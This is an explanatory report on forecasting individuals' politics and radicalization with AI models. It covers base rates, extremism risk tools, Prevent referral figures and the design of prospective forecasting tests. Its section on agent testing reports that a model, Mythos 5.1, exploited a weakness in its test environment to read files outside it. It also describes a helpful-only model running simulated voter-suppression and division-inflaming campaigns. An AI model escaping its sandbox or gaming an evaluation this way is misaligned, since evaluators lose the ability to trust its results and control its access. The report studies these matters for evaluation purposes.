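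AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, so results from older models may soon be out of date. Park and colleagues' best twins scored 0.86 with GPT-4o and 0.92 with Claude Opus 5.5, relative to people's own consistency, though other changes to the study may have contributed. But these scores measure how well the twins inferred people's present views, and better inference improves a forecast only as far as present views determine later ones.

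### Shocks, new issues and noise

No model can learn from today's data that someone will lose a job or marry a person with different politics in three years. Stronger models may forecast public events such as recessions better, but they would also have to predict how each person will react. Even with the actual news, ConsumerSim predicted individual changes very weakly.

Models can sometimes forecast views on new parties and issues, since old posts gave some indication of who would later support Trump and how Americans would react to the Paris attacks. Forecasts are more likely to fail when a new issue divides people who used to agree, as the rise of ISIS divided supporters of Syria's Islamist rebels. A strong language model might anticipate some of these splits by reasoning about the groups' aims, which a model that only counts hashtags cannot do.

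Noise in people's answers also limits the accuracy of any model, though predicting an average over several questions reduces this noise. Noise matters least for party identification, but so few people switch party that a stronger model could barely improve on the accuracy of a baseline that predicts no change. The stronger model would be useful for identifying the people who do switch.

### Why group forecasts can improve while individual forecasts stay weak

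Errors about individuals partly cancel when a forecaster predicts a group's total. Suppose a million people voted for Trump and a million for Biden in 2020, and that 3% of the first group and 5% of the second switch sides, the rates Pew found. A forecaster who knows only those rates would predict a net gain of 20,000 votes for the Republicans. If people decide independently, the actual gain will be within about 550 votes of that prediction 95% of the time. The forecaster still couldn't tell which people will make up the roughly 80,000 who switch.

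Errors in the same direction do not cancel out in a group forecast. If a scandal doubles the rate of switching in one party, the forecast will be wrong by tens of thousands of votes. A better model can improve group forecasts by correcting these shared errors, without more information about individuals.

Wang and colleagues compared how well older and newer models predict how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. The group figures in the table are the models' average error in estimating four gaps between what one party believes and what the other reports. The real gaps ranged from 24 to 38 points.

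| Older model → newer model | Error in the group gaps (points) | Correlation for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini → GPT-5.4 | 44.8 → 23.3 | 0.190 → 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 → 69.4 | 0.017 → 0.111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0 → 15.8 | 0.195 → 0.187 |

The group error fell by nearly half between the two OpenAI models, but the share of individual variation they explained rose only from about 4% to 5%. Even these gains may overstate the progress, because GPT-4.1-mini was a small, cheap model. The newer models still did poorly at the group level, with errors more than half the size of the average gap in every case.

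Real survey answers can correct much of a model's error about groups. In a related test, correcting GPT-5.4 with 500 human responses cut its average error from 26.5 to 3.7 points, though the responses came from the same survey as the target figures. This kind of correction shifts every prediction for a group by the same amount, so it cannot improve the ranking of people within the group.

Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, used OpenAI models to reconstruct the 2021 Czech election. They gave the models ten facts about each of 3,880 survey respondents, such as age, region, income and interest in politics, and had them estimate each person's chance of voting and of choosing each party. The summed estimates came close to the official result. The researchers did not assume that the individual predictions were accurate, but relied on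 errors canceling out in the totals. The reconstruction was not a forecast, because the models' training data extended to at least October 2023 and probably included the result.

#### Forecasting how groups' values change

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the views of groups. They used the World Values Survey, which questions new samples of people in many countries every few years. They divided the American and Chinese respondents into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income and recorded each group's most common answer to each question. They trained language models on how these answers changed between 2006 and 2011 in the United States and between 2007 and 2012 in China. The models then predicted the groups' answers in 2017 and 2018 from their earlier ones.

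For the American groups, the best model scored 54 out of 100 when given only a description of each group. Training it and giving it the group's previous answer raised the score to 76, and adding an analysis of major events raised it to 80. The gain from the event analysis ranged from almost nothing to ten points across models.

These results do not yet show that the models can forecast change. Each prompt contained the group's previous answer, but Pi and colleagues do not report how accurate it would be to simply repeat that answer. The events happened after the earlier survey, so nobody could have used them to make a forecast in 2011 or 2012. The models also came out years after the 2017 and 2018 surveys and may have learned the results from published reports. Some groups were tiny, including one with seven people in 2011 and 18 in 2017, so their most common answer could change by chance.

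Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can forecast an individual's views. The survey samples different people each time, and a group's most common answer can stay the same while many of its members change their minds.

#### Why individual predictions cluster near the average

A model that cannot tell people in a group apart makes the smallest errors by predicting roughly the group's average for each person, so its predictions vary much less than people's real answers. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four models estimated people's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. The real answers had a standard deviation of 2.3, while the models' estimates had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4. Three models' average estimates were within about 0.3 points of the real average of 7.0.

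*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (2026) tested six newer models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Their estimates also varied too little but mostly kept the real differences between social groups. In the earlier study, however, the models estimated about the same effect of income on satisfaction everywhere, although income made more difference in less developed countries.

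### Which models the studies used

The strongest models in these studies mostly did inference or simulation, not forecasting.

| Task | Models | Predicted later answers or events? |
|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes at age 15 | Conventional methods from 2017 | Yes |
| Births in the Netherlands | A language model, a version of life2vec and conventional methods, in 2024 | Yes |
| Values of American and Chinese groups | Small open models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Max | Yes, for groups |
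| Dutch panel members' answers | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and others | Yes |
| Czech election | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | No |
| Partisans' beliefs about the other party | GPT-5.4 and others | No |
| Answers of interviewed Americans | Claude Opus 5.5 | Only two weeks later |
| Simulated American publics | GPT-6.1 Sol and others | No |

The tests in the table that forecast individuals' answers to political questions over more than two weeks used OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-6.1 Sol. Forecasts with the latest models could do better than the published ones.

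## Predicting radicalization

Police, schools and online platforms also try to forecast whether a person will come to support violence for a cause or commit it, both of which are much rarer than a switch of party. Researchers call both radicalization, but most people who support such violence never commit it. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence. Even a model that perfectly identified people with radical beliefs would be of little use for predicting who will commit violence, because by that estimate more than 99% of the people it flagged never would.

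Studies of radicalization measure four things. Radical attitudes are approval of political violence or of groups that commit it, and radical intentions are a stated willingness to take part. Joining means becoming active in an extremist community. Radical behavior means committing violence, from politically motivated vandalism to terrorism. There is far more evidence about attitudes than about violence, because attitudes are easy to survey, while attackers are rare and hard to study.

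### Risk factors

Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled 127 studies from 20 countries, most of them wealthy democracies, and calculated how strongly each of about 100 personal characteristics correlates with radical attitudes, intentions and violence. The table shows some of these correlations. Brackets mark correlations that may be zero, and a dash means there was no estimate.

| Characteristic | Attitudes | Intentions | Violence |
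|---|---|---|---|
| More education | −0.07 | (−0.03) | (−0.04) |
| Being an immigrant | (0.01) | −0.22 | (0.05) |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | (0.06) | 0.19 |
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | (0.20) |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Friends involved in crime or extremism | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Earlier imprisonment | – | – | 0.63 |

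Education and immigration status, which often come up in public debate, are almost unrelated to approval of violence. Religiosity is too, with a correlation of 0.05, and the true correlation may be zero. The strongest predictors are those also associated with ordinary crime, such as a criminal record. Earlier imprisonment has the highest figure in the table, but that figure is based on only two estimates.

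The same trait can be linked to radical attitudes and to violence with different strengths. Being male is only weakly linked to radical attitudes but fairly strongly linked to violence. A model trained to detect attitudes would therefore give sex little weight, and would make little use of one of the clearer differences between people who commit political violence and people who don't.

The correlations with violence are less useful for forecasting than they look. Some of the studies compare a group of terrorists with a group of other people, and the size of the correlation depends on the proportion of terrorists in the sample. Suppose researchers compare 100 attackers with 100 other people and find a correlation of 0.30 between radical attitudes and violence. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUC is about 0.67. In a population with one attacker per 100,000 people, the same difference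 between the two groups would give a correlation of about 0.002.

Most of the evidence also comes from one-off surveys, which made up 186 of the 206 samples in the review. Only nine samples followed people over time, and they left too little time between interviews to catch people before they became radical. A person may become angry at the state and then approve of violence, or join a violent movement and learn from it to be angry. The pooled correlations don't show which came first, so they are mostly evidence about inferring people's current views rather than forecasting future ones. Separate studies also contradict each other. Some have found more unemployment among terrorists than in the general population, but one study of Palestinian terrorists found that 90% had full-time jobs, compared with 60% of the population.

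#### Which factors survive together

Many of these characteristics overlap. Someone who feels at one with a movement is probably also committed to it and angry on its behalf, so listing each correlation separately counts the same thing several times. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the 12 factors most strongly linked to intentions against one another. They surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries in early 2023. Participants were supporters of the governing party in most countries, and Muslims or Hindus in others. The survey measured radical intentions by how much people agreed with six statements, such as that they would physically attack people who ridicule or oppose their group.

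Three factors stood out in every type of analysis: believing that violence can be justified, an obsessive attachment to the cause, and feeling discriminated against for supporting it. Feeling at one with the group, which had the highest correlation with intentions in the earlier review (0.52), added little once these three were known. The cause people supported also mattered little.

Their model was a large set of decision trees. Its errors imply that it accounted for about 54% of the variation in people's stated willingness to use violence, far more than most of the political estimates in earlier sections. But all the answers came from the same questionnaire, and some of the questions measured something similar to the outcome. People who think violence is sometimes justified are, unsurprisingly, more willing to say they would use it. Careless answers could also have inflated the result,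 because someone who clicks a high number on every question looks both obsessed and violent.

Bélanger and colleagues also surveyed 80 men imprisoned in Spain for jihadist offenses. Obsessive attachment and justifying violence were again strongly linked to radical intentions, while the link with perceived discrimination was weaker and may be zero. Because the men were surveyed after their offenses, the result helps show which prisoners still endorse violence, but not which members of the public will become terrorists.

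### Attackers compared with the public

A warning sign is informative only if it is more common among attackers than among everyone else. Researchers had often counted such signs among terrorists without checking how common they were in the general population. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few studies here whose outcome is violence. It surveyed 2,108 members of the public about characteristics already recorded for 125 lone-actor terrorists, people who had carried out or planned an attack alone.

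People may not admit to sensitive behavior, so the researchers asked in two ways. Some participants answered each question directly. Others saw lists of statements and reported how many applied to them, but not which ones. The researchers estimated how many people the sensitive statement applied to by comparing these totals with those of a group whose lists left it out. This method is supposed to produce more honest answers, but it gave lower estimates than the direct questions, so the researchers relied on the direct answers.

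The attackers more often had attitudes that support crime or violence, signs of what the researchers call cognitive susceptibility, and contact with extremism. The public more often had protective characteristics but also reported more stressful situations than the attackers, so a recent personal crisis may be a poor warning sign. The comparison of stress isn't quite fair, because members of the public described their own lives, while researchers pieced together the attackers' lives from records, which probably miss many private troubles.

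Clemmow and colleagues conclude that no single factor predicts violent extremism. Even a strong factor would not, because attackers are rare. If a factor is present in 60% of attackers and 10% of other people, and a population of 10 million includes 100 future attackers, then about a million people have the factor and 60 of them are future attackers. Someone with the factor is six times as likely to attack as a randomly chosen person, but the chance is still only about one in 17,000.

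Signs that distinguish radicals from the public may not distinguish violent radicals from peaceful ones. Clemmow and colleagues cite a study by Bartlett and Miller that found no difference between terrorists and nonviolent radicals in alienation, experience of discrimination or religiosity. According to *Beyond binary*, a study of different roles in terrorism, earlier comparisons of this kind used only background facts such as age, marital status and citizenship. These are easy to collect, but most don't change in the months before an attack, when warning signs would be most useful to a forecaster.

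### Classifiers of online support

Online data could supply signals that change over time. The best-known classifier in this field is the ISIS model by Magdy and colleagues. Its labels came from the name people used for the group, so it measures support. The researchers say they studied ideological supporters, not fighters on the ground.

Some of their other findings show that such a model would be hard to use in practice. About 32% of the supporters' accounts were created in September and October 2014, around the start of the American bombing campaign, and a model that relies on old posts can't make predictions for accounts that have none. The researchers could also match only 4.4% of supporters to a country, compared with 24% of opponents, because supporters more often left the location blank or wrote something like "in the wide world". A police force would often not know whether a flagged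 account belonged to someone in its area.

Online support may not even correlate with joining. *ISIS at its apogee* (Ceron, Curini and Iacus, 2018) analyzed 26.2 million Arabic tweets about ISIS from July 2014 to January 2015. An algorithm trained on a hand-sorted sample estimated the share of supportive tweets in each country directly, without classifying each tweet. This method is more accurate for totals but gives no information about any individual. The researchers then compared the shares with the number of people who had left each country to fight for ISIS.

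Countries with more online support for ISIS had sent it fewer fighters. Ceron and colleagues suggest that sympathizers surrounded by critics feel isolated and become more likely to leave to fight. They infer that removing supporters' accounts could backfire. A comparison of countries is weak evidence for this, because countries also differ in other ways, such as how easy it is to reach Syria and how dangerous it is to praise ISIS in public. The result doesn't show that a person who praises ISIS online is less likely to join it, but it is a good reason not to use the number of supportive posts as a measure of recruitment.

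The Reddit study of future r/The_Donald members comes closest to following people into a community, but that forum was large and legal. Members of a violent group are much rarer and have good reasons to hide.

#### What language models change

A modern language model would handle sarcasm, quotation and context much better than Magdy and colleagues' model, and could distinguish a person who shares an ISIS video to condemn it from one who shares it to recruit. It would also not require thousands of labeled accounts for each new movement. The British Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) mentions tests of new ways to spot people at risk of radicalization online, but does not specify the technology used.

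Language models can also give confidence ratings with their predictions, as GPT-4o did when inferring people's party, and a platform could use these ratings to flag only the most confident predictions. However, a model that exaggerates how closely opinions follow politics, as the simulations did, might predict that someone with strong but lawful views also approves of violence.

### Why rare groups produce mostly false alarms

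The precision of any classifier depends on how common the target group is. If $p$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity (or recall) and $c$ the specificity (the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves out), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The ISIS model was about 87% accurate in a test evenly balanced between supporters and non-supporters. If it were 87% accurate for each group in a population of 100,000 people, 1% of whom were supporters, it would flag 870 of the 1,000 supporters and 12,870 of the 99,000 non-supporters. Only about 6% of the 13,740 people flagged would be supporters.

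| Supporters in the population | Precision if 87% right for both groups | Precision if 99% right for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 99% |
| 20% | 63% | 96% |
| 1% | 6% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 9% |

The 20% row roughly matches the mix Magdy and colleagues collected before they balanced the groups. The last column shows what a much better model could achieve. At a base rate of 1%, even a model that is right 99% of the time would be wrong about half the people it flagged.

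A platform could raise precision by flagging fewer people. If 1% of users were supporters, and a model found only a fifth of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, two-thirds of its flags would be correct. The supporters it found would mostly be those who are open about their support, and a human moderator could probably have found many of them without a model.

Violence is much rarer than radicalization. Suppose a population of 10 million contains 100 future attackers, and a model has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which is far better than any study has shown to be possible. The model would correctly flag 90 attackers, but it would also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Roughly one flagged person in 1,100 would be a future attacker.

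Investigating 100,000 people to find 90 future attackers would overwhelm any police force, and nearly all of the people investigated would be innocent. For half of its flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only 90 people, which requires a specificity of about 99.999%. That figure would be hard to verify, because a test would have to follow millions of people for years to see who attacked.

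These examples also assume that the error rates stay the same outside the test. The opponents in the ISIS test had written at least ten tweets about the group, most of them hostile. Journalists, researchers and people with relatives in Syria might look more like supporters than those opponents did, and a model used on the public would have to classify many such people.

### Professional tools

Prisons and police forces mostly assess the risk of extremist violence with structured tools. The tools list things to look for, and a trained assessor uses the evidence on each to reach an overall judgment.

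The VERA-2R (Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, second version, revised) has 34 main indicators. They cover beliefs, social contacts and intentions, personal history and ability to carry out an attack, motivation, and factors that lower the risk. Professionals in the Netherlands and other European countries use it, mainly for people suspected or convicted of terrorist offenses. The ERG22+ (Extremism Risk Guidance) has 22 factors, with 13 on engagement with a cause, six on intent and three on capability. The "plus" means that assessors can add other relevant factors. The prison and probation service in England and Wales uses it for convicted extremists.

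Germany's RADAR-iTE works like a questionnaire. The Federal Criminal Police Office developed it with psychologists at the University of Konstanz to assess people whom the police already know as militant Salafists, followers of a violent Islamist movement. An officer answers set questions about the person's life and behavior, and the answers determine a risk category that helps the police decide whom to watch most closely. The tool deliberately focuses on what people have done rather than on how religious they are or what they believe, which fits the weak link between radical beliefs and violence.

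There is little evidence on how well these tools forecast violence. *Identifying risk factors for Jihadist terrorist offenders committing homicide* compared the VERA-2R indicators of jihadist offenders who had killed with those of other terrorist offenders, and found differences on some of them. The sample was small, the comparison group mixed several kinds of offense, and the researchers couldn't test combinations of indicators. The study also used offenders whose crimes were already known, so it did not test forecasting. Published work on the ERG22+ has mainly examined which factors tend to occur together and whether different assessors agree, which does not establish that they are right about who is dangerous.

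Risk assessment tools are hard to validate because the authorities watch, treat or imprison people rated as high risk, so nobody learns what those people would have done otherwise. Few of the people assessed attack anyone, which also makes validation harder. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that most tools have no evidence-based weights for their items and so treat a weak factor much like a strong one. They cite work suggesting that this produces many false positives. The correlations they report could help to set the weights, though most concern attitudes.

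### What happens to people referred to Prevent

In Britain's Prevent program, teachers, doctors, social workers, relatives and others refer someone to the police when they worry that the person is becoming radicalized. According to the Home Office, specialist officers then assess the case with a structured tool, the Prevent Assessment Framework. They close the case, direct the person to other services or pass the case to a Channel panel, a local group that includes the council, the police and health services. The panel can offer mentoring, education or other support, which the person can refuse.

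The UK's anti-terror scheme received a record 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025 (Rennolds, 2026, *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*). Panels discussed 2,159 of these cases, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They adopted 1,810, or 18% of all referrals (STV News, *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*). About four in five referrals therefore never reached a panel, but panels adopted 84% of the cases they discussed.

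Over a longer period, a smaller share of referrals leads to support. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) reports more than 66,000 referrals since 2015, more than 12,850 cases considered by panels and over 5,700 people who agreed to an intervention, about 9% of referrals. The referrals came from people who had usually met the person they referred, not from a model reading strangers' posts.

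The share of referrals that panels adopt varies with the reason for concern. Of all referrals, 56% involved no identified ideology, and panels adopted only 7% of those. The figures imply that they adopted about three in ten of the rest. Referrals of children show the same pattern. Education Business' *Two-thirds of Prevent referrals from schools sent back* describes an analysis by the Children's Commissioner for England of 4,715 children referred in the year to March 2025. The authorities closed 79% of the cases without taking them further, including 86% of those without a clear ideology and 60% of those with one.

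Adoption means that a panel judged a person susceptible and in need of help. Few of the people adopted would have attacked anyone, so 18% overstates the program's precision in finding future terrorists. GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says* quotes a critical report's figure that more than 90% of the 58,000 people referred since 2015 raised no counter-terrorism concerns. This figure errs in the other direction. It is close to the share who never agreed to an intervention, but support is voluntary, so some of those people may have been at risk and said no, and the police handle some of the more serious cases themselves.

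The adoption rate is also unstable. It was 11% in the previous 12 months, and referrals also rose by 39%, so the number of adopted cases more than doubled in a year. People may have made better referrals after the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024 drew attention to the program, or panels may have lowered their threshold. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) warns that panels now discuss more borderline cases, which raises the risk that different areas will decide similar cases differently. There are 159 panels, so a typical one discussed about 14 cases in the year, too few to learn which cases lead to violence. The National Audit Office also found it inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism, though it saw evidence that the program helps the people who receive support.

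A referral system can be wrong about most of the people it flags and also fail to act on one who goes on to kill. The Southport attacker was referred to the UK's Prevent program three times between 2019 and 2021, and The New Arab's *Referrals to UK's controversial Prevent scheme surge, with most involving children* describes a review that found officials had closed his file too early. Anderson (2025) examined this case and one other in an official report.

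### Ranking cases already under review

Supporters of prediction reasonably answer the base-rate problem by noting that a model can be run only on cases officers already have, rather than on the whole population. Officers must decide which of those cases to look at first, and a weak signal may help them.

Suppose officers are reviewing 1,000 people, ten of whom would commit violence if nobody intervened, and have time to look closely at 200. If they choose at random, they will reach two of the ten on average. If they use a model with an AUC of 0.70 and its scores follow bell curves, the 200 highest-ranked people will include four or five of the ten. The model more than doubles the number found without extra work, but more than 190 of the 200 are not future attackers, and about half of the ten are ranked too low to be examined.

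The same model would be useless on the general public. If it ranked all 10 million people in the earlier example, the top 200 would contain an average of 0.04 of the 100 future attackers. The model works in the first case because teachers, relatives and police officers have already narrowed millions of people down to a thousand.

The argument holds only if the model can separate dangerous from harmless people among those already under review, which a test against the general public can't establish. Contact with extremists distinguishes attackers from the public, but if nearly everyone under review has had such contact, it doesn't help officers decide whom to see first. The model must also add to what officers already know from the file. A score that mostly reflects a person's criminal record would be of little use to someone who has just read it.

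If officers still review every case, a low score only delays the review of a dangerous person. If they close low-scoring cases to save time, a weak model will lead them to miss about half of the people they are looking for, and a low score might make it easier to close a file like the Southport attacker's. A high score should also have mild consequences, such as an earlier conversation or an offer of help, since nearly everyone who gets one is harmless. Using it to justify surveillance or arrest would do far more harm, even where the law allows it.

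So few people under review go on to commit violence that a developer would be tempted to train the model on past decisions instead, such as which referrals the panels adopted. The model would then learn to imitate the panels, including any inconsistencies between areas. It could score very well in tests because it would be predicting officials' decisions rather than the behavior of the people they assess.

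## How to test AI models for this ability

A model trained to copy officials' decisions can score well without forecasting anything, so buyers and regulators need to test forecasting itself. AI developers call a test of what a model can do a capability evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report for Claude Sonnet 5, describes a typical one, in which the model had to predict and design RNA sequences and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 human specialists. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reported the best score. If it had tested only the finished product, it could have mistaken refusals for inability.

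No AI developer or public institute appears to have published a test of how well a model infers or forecasts an individual's politics. The related tests that developers publish mostly measure whether a model agrees to help.

### What developers test and what they forbid

The most relevant tests are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model released with two levels of safeguards. One set of simulated conversations covers influence operations, including requests to profile dissidents and activists. The simulated user gradually reveals the deceptive purpose, and even partial help counts as a failure. Another set covers tracking and surveillance, where Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor. When given control of a computer, Mythos 5.1 refused about 86% of 112 harmful tasks, some involving surveillance, while Claude Opus 5 refused 94%. A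 model that agreed to profile an activist would fail these tests whether or not the profile was accurate.

Anthropic measures ability in one political area by having a model run covert campaigns on simulated social media. In one scenario, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 tried to lower turnout for a candidate, and in another it looked for divisions between demographic groups and inflamed them. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and Claude simulated the targets. A forecasting test on simulated voters would share the problem of simulated targets, and those voters would be easier to predict than real ones because they follow their party too closely.

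Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 test prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. They test how a model handles election requests, not what it can work out about the person making them.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to classify people by their behavior or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes, or to predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also forbid using its models to decide which voter should receive which campaign message, but allow campaigns to use them to analyze data and summarize polls.

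The rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* depend more on method and purpose. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Customers may not infer political opinions from biometric data, such as faces, or track people's online activity without their consent. They may not compile dossiers on people to harass, surveil or harm them. Anthropic named voter targeting as a prohibited use in a 2025 update, but the current policy does not. Whether a campaign may paste one voter's public posts into Claude and ask for the voter's party therefore depends on whether that counts as tracking. The rules for agents are stricter. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids building profiles based on sensitive characteristics, whatever the purpose.

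Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, does not mention political views, and allows scientific exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic also make exceptions for some government customers, so their public rules are an incomplete guide to how their models are used.

These policies affect who could run a test. Anthropic permits analysis that people have agreed to, which should cover a panel of consenting participants. OpenAI permits model evaluation, but its ban on inferring sensitive attributes has no exception for consent. The company also prohibits unsolicited safety testing, so an outside team would be wise to get its written approval first.

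### A forecast test on real people

A sound test could run as follows.

1. Recruit a panel in several countries. Tell members that a model will read their answers, and any posts they choose to share, in order to forecast their politics, and include only those who agree. Keep surveying people who won't share posts, because those who share may be unusual.
2. Survey the panel and freeze the data on a fixed date. The outcome must come from after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Fable 5.1's cutoff is June 2026, so a panel surveyed that spring and again after the November midterms would have suited it. An older panel also works if its latest wave came after the cutoff.
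3. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings. For each person, have the model give a probability for every possible answer, and average several runs.
4. Register the forecasts before the next wave. A list of predicted political views is too sensitive to publish, so the team can publish a hash instead, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone later edits the file, the code will no longer match.
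5. Register rival forecasts for the same people at the same time. These should include no change, the average of each person's past answers, a forecast from demographics alone, and a simple regression fitted to the changes between two earlier waves. Each member's own estimate of how likely they are to change is another cheap rival.
6. Survey the panel again and score every forecast, first for everyone and then separately for people who changed and people who did not. The skill score shows whether the model's probabilities beat the best rival's.
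7. Report the results by country and by how politically active people are.

The team should report accuracy separately by country and by level of political activity, because a good average can come entirely from activists in one country. They should measure activity before the forecast, for example by how often someone posts about politics. If the model does well only on the most active fifth, its developer cannot claim that it works for the general public.

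The team should also check whether the probabilities are calibrated in each country, because a correction that works for Americans may not work for Germans. Wang and colleagues estimated a correction on one group of survey respondents and applied it to another, but they did not count the result as validated accuracy because they had no real answers from the second group to check it against.

#### Deciding who has changed

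At the ten-day switching rate of 8.1% mentioned earlier, careless answers alone could make about 80 people in a panel of 1,000 appear to change their views. If half of 80 apparent changes came from careless answers, a model that forecast every real change but none of the careless ones would have a detection rate of only 50%.

Researchers can better separate real changes of view from survey errors by asking each question twice in every wave, about two weeks apart. Someone counts as a changer only if they chose one side both times in the first wave and the other side both times in the next. About three people in 1,000 would pass this check by accident if errors are equally likely for everyone, and about 20 would if the errors all come from a minority who answer at random. The extra surveys cost money, but without them a model's score for changers could mostly reflect how well it guesses survey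 errors.

### How many people the test needs

If 8% of 1,000 people change sides, the test has 80 changers. If the model detects a share $d$ of $n$ changers, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $n = 80$, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%. The 920 people whose views did not change do not narrow that range.

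| People who complete the test | Changers at 8% | Margin (points) | Changers at 3% | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | ±15.5 | 15 | ±25.3 |
| 1,000 | 80 | ±11.0 | 30 | ±17.9 |
| 4,000 | 320 | ±5.5 | 120 | ±8.9 |
| 10,000 | 800 | ±3.5 | 300 | ±5.7 |

The 3% columns are closer to real party switching, since 3% of Trump's 2020 voters switched to Harris. Splitting the sample makes the margins much wider. If a country contributes 80 changers and the team divides them into three levels of political activity, each group has about 27 people and a margin of 19 points. The team also has to recruit enough people to allow for dropout and skipped questions, which together removed about half of the participants in the 2026 consumer-confidence panel in eight weeks.

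Detection rates can be compared only if every method flags the same number of people, because a model that flags everybody finds every changer. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 people in a test change their views, and the model and the regression each flag the 200 people they rate as most likely to change. Random flagging would find about 16 of the 80. The model finds 40 and the regression finds 32, including 24 people whom both find. The model's detection rate is 10 points higher, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Even a test of 1,000 people may be too small to show that a complex model beats a simple regression.

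### When memory passes for forecasting

Large language models are trained on online text, which can include posts a person wrote after the date a tester wants to forecast from. If a columnist announced in 2024 that they had left their party, the announcement may be in a 2026 model's training data. A tester who gives that model the columnist's posts up to 2022 and asks it to predict their party in 2024 could mistake a memorized answer for a forecast. The risk is greatest for politicians, journalists and people who post a great deal under one username.

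A few such people can distort a whole test. Suppose 20 of the 80 changers are public figures whose switches the model has memorized, and the model has no forecasting ability. It flags those 20 and a random 180 of the other 980 people, which catches about 11 more changers. Its detection rate is 39%, almost twice the 20% expected by chance. Among the 60 changers whose switches it has not memorized, the rate is 18%, slightly below chance.

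A model can also benefit from hindsight about groups. Its training data may not cover a particular young man from Texas, but it does cover how young men in Texas voted in 2024, which nobody knew in 2022. Removing names does not solve this problem.

Several checks can reveal whether a model has memorized information about the people it is tested on. The simplest is to give the model only a name or username and ask for the person's later views. If it beats a guess from demographics, it has probably memorized something about them. Testers can also remove the names from the posts and ask the model who wrote them. The most informative check compares outcomes from before and after the training cutoff for the same panel. If the model is good at identifying who changed their views before the cutoff but bad at identifying who changed afterward, it was probably relying on memorized information. The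 two periods may differ in difficulty, though, so testers should check whether the regression's score also falls.

*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* includes a check for memorization. It uses a simulation to reconstruct official monthly confidence figures going back to 2014, which the language model might have read. The model could often recognize the period even when the data carried no dates, but its errors in recalling the figures did not carry over into the simulation's forecasts. The simulation also beat the no-change baseline by the most in months whose figure the model could not recall. This is good evidence that the forecasts did not come from memory, but it covers only a national index, so memory of individuals needs a separate check.

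These checks can miss partial memorization, so they are a poor substitute for a prospective test, in which the model cannot have memorized the answers because nobody has given them yet.

### Testing a model and testing an agent

A model tested alone receives a fixed file on each person, so every method works from the same information. An agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser, might also search for the person, so its score combines skill at finding information with skill at interpreting it. The agent test is closer to how a campaign or a police force would use the technology, but the model test measures interpretation separately. A full evaluation should run both on the same panel.

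An agent may also look up the answer instead of inferring it, since some American states publish voters' party registration. For a forecast, the record supplies only the baseline prediction that the person's politics won't change. The testers should log what the agent found and score its steps separately, including whether it found the right person, since many people share a name. They should also give the regression any facts the agent found, to see whether the language model adds anything beyond the search.

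Retrospective tests of agents are very hard to run cleanly. A search in 2026 for someone's views in 2022 will return later pages, and date filters miss old pages that have since been updated. Agents may also find the answers in files they aren't supposed to reach. During outside testing, a partner of Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. A tester who stores the later survey answers on the same system therefore risks measuring the agent's ability to find them instead of its ability to forecast. A prospective test avoids this risk because the answers don't exist yet when the agent makes its forecast.

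Consent is also harder to handle, because panel members can agree to a search for information about themselves, but the results will include relatives and friends who have not consented. The testers can tell the agent to ignore other people's pages and delete whatever it collects about them, but they cannot guarantee that it won't read those pages.

Safeguards complicate both kinds of test. A public model may refuse to guess some people's politics, and if it refuses more often for people with extreme views, its score will be based on an unusually moderate group. Testers should report refusals separately and use the no-change forecast wherever the model refuses. Only a developer, or an evaluator working with one, can measure the ability without safeguards.

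### Whether to publish the results

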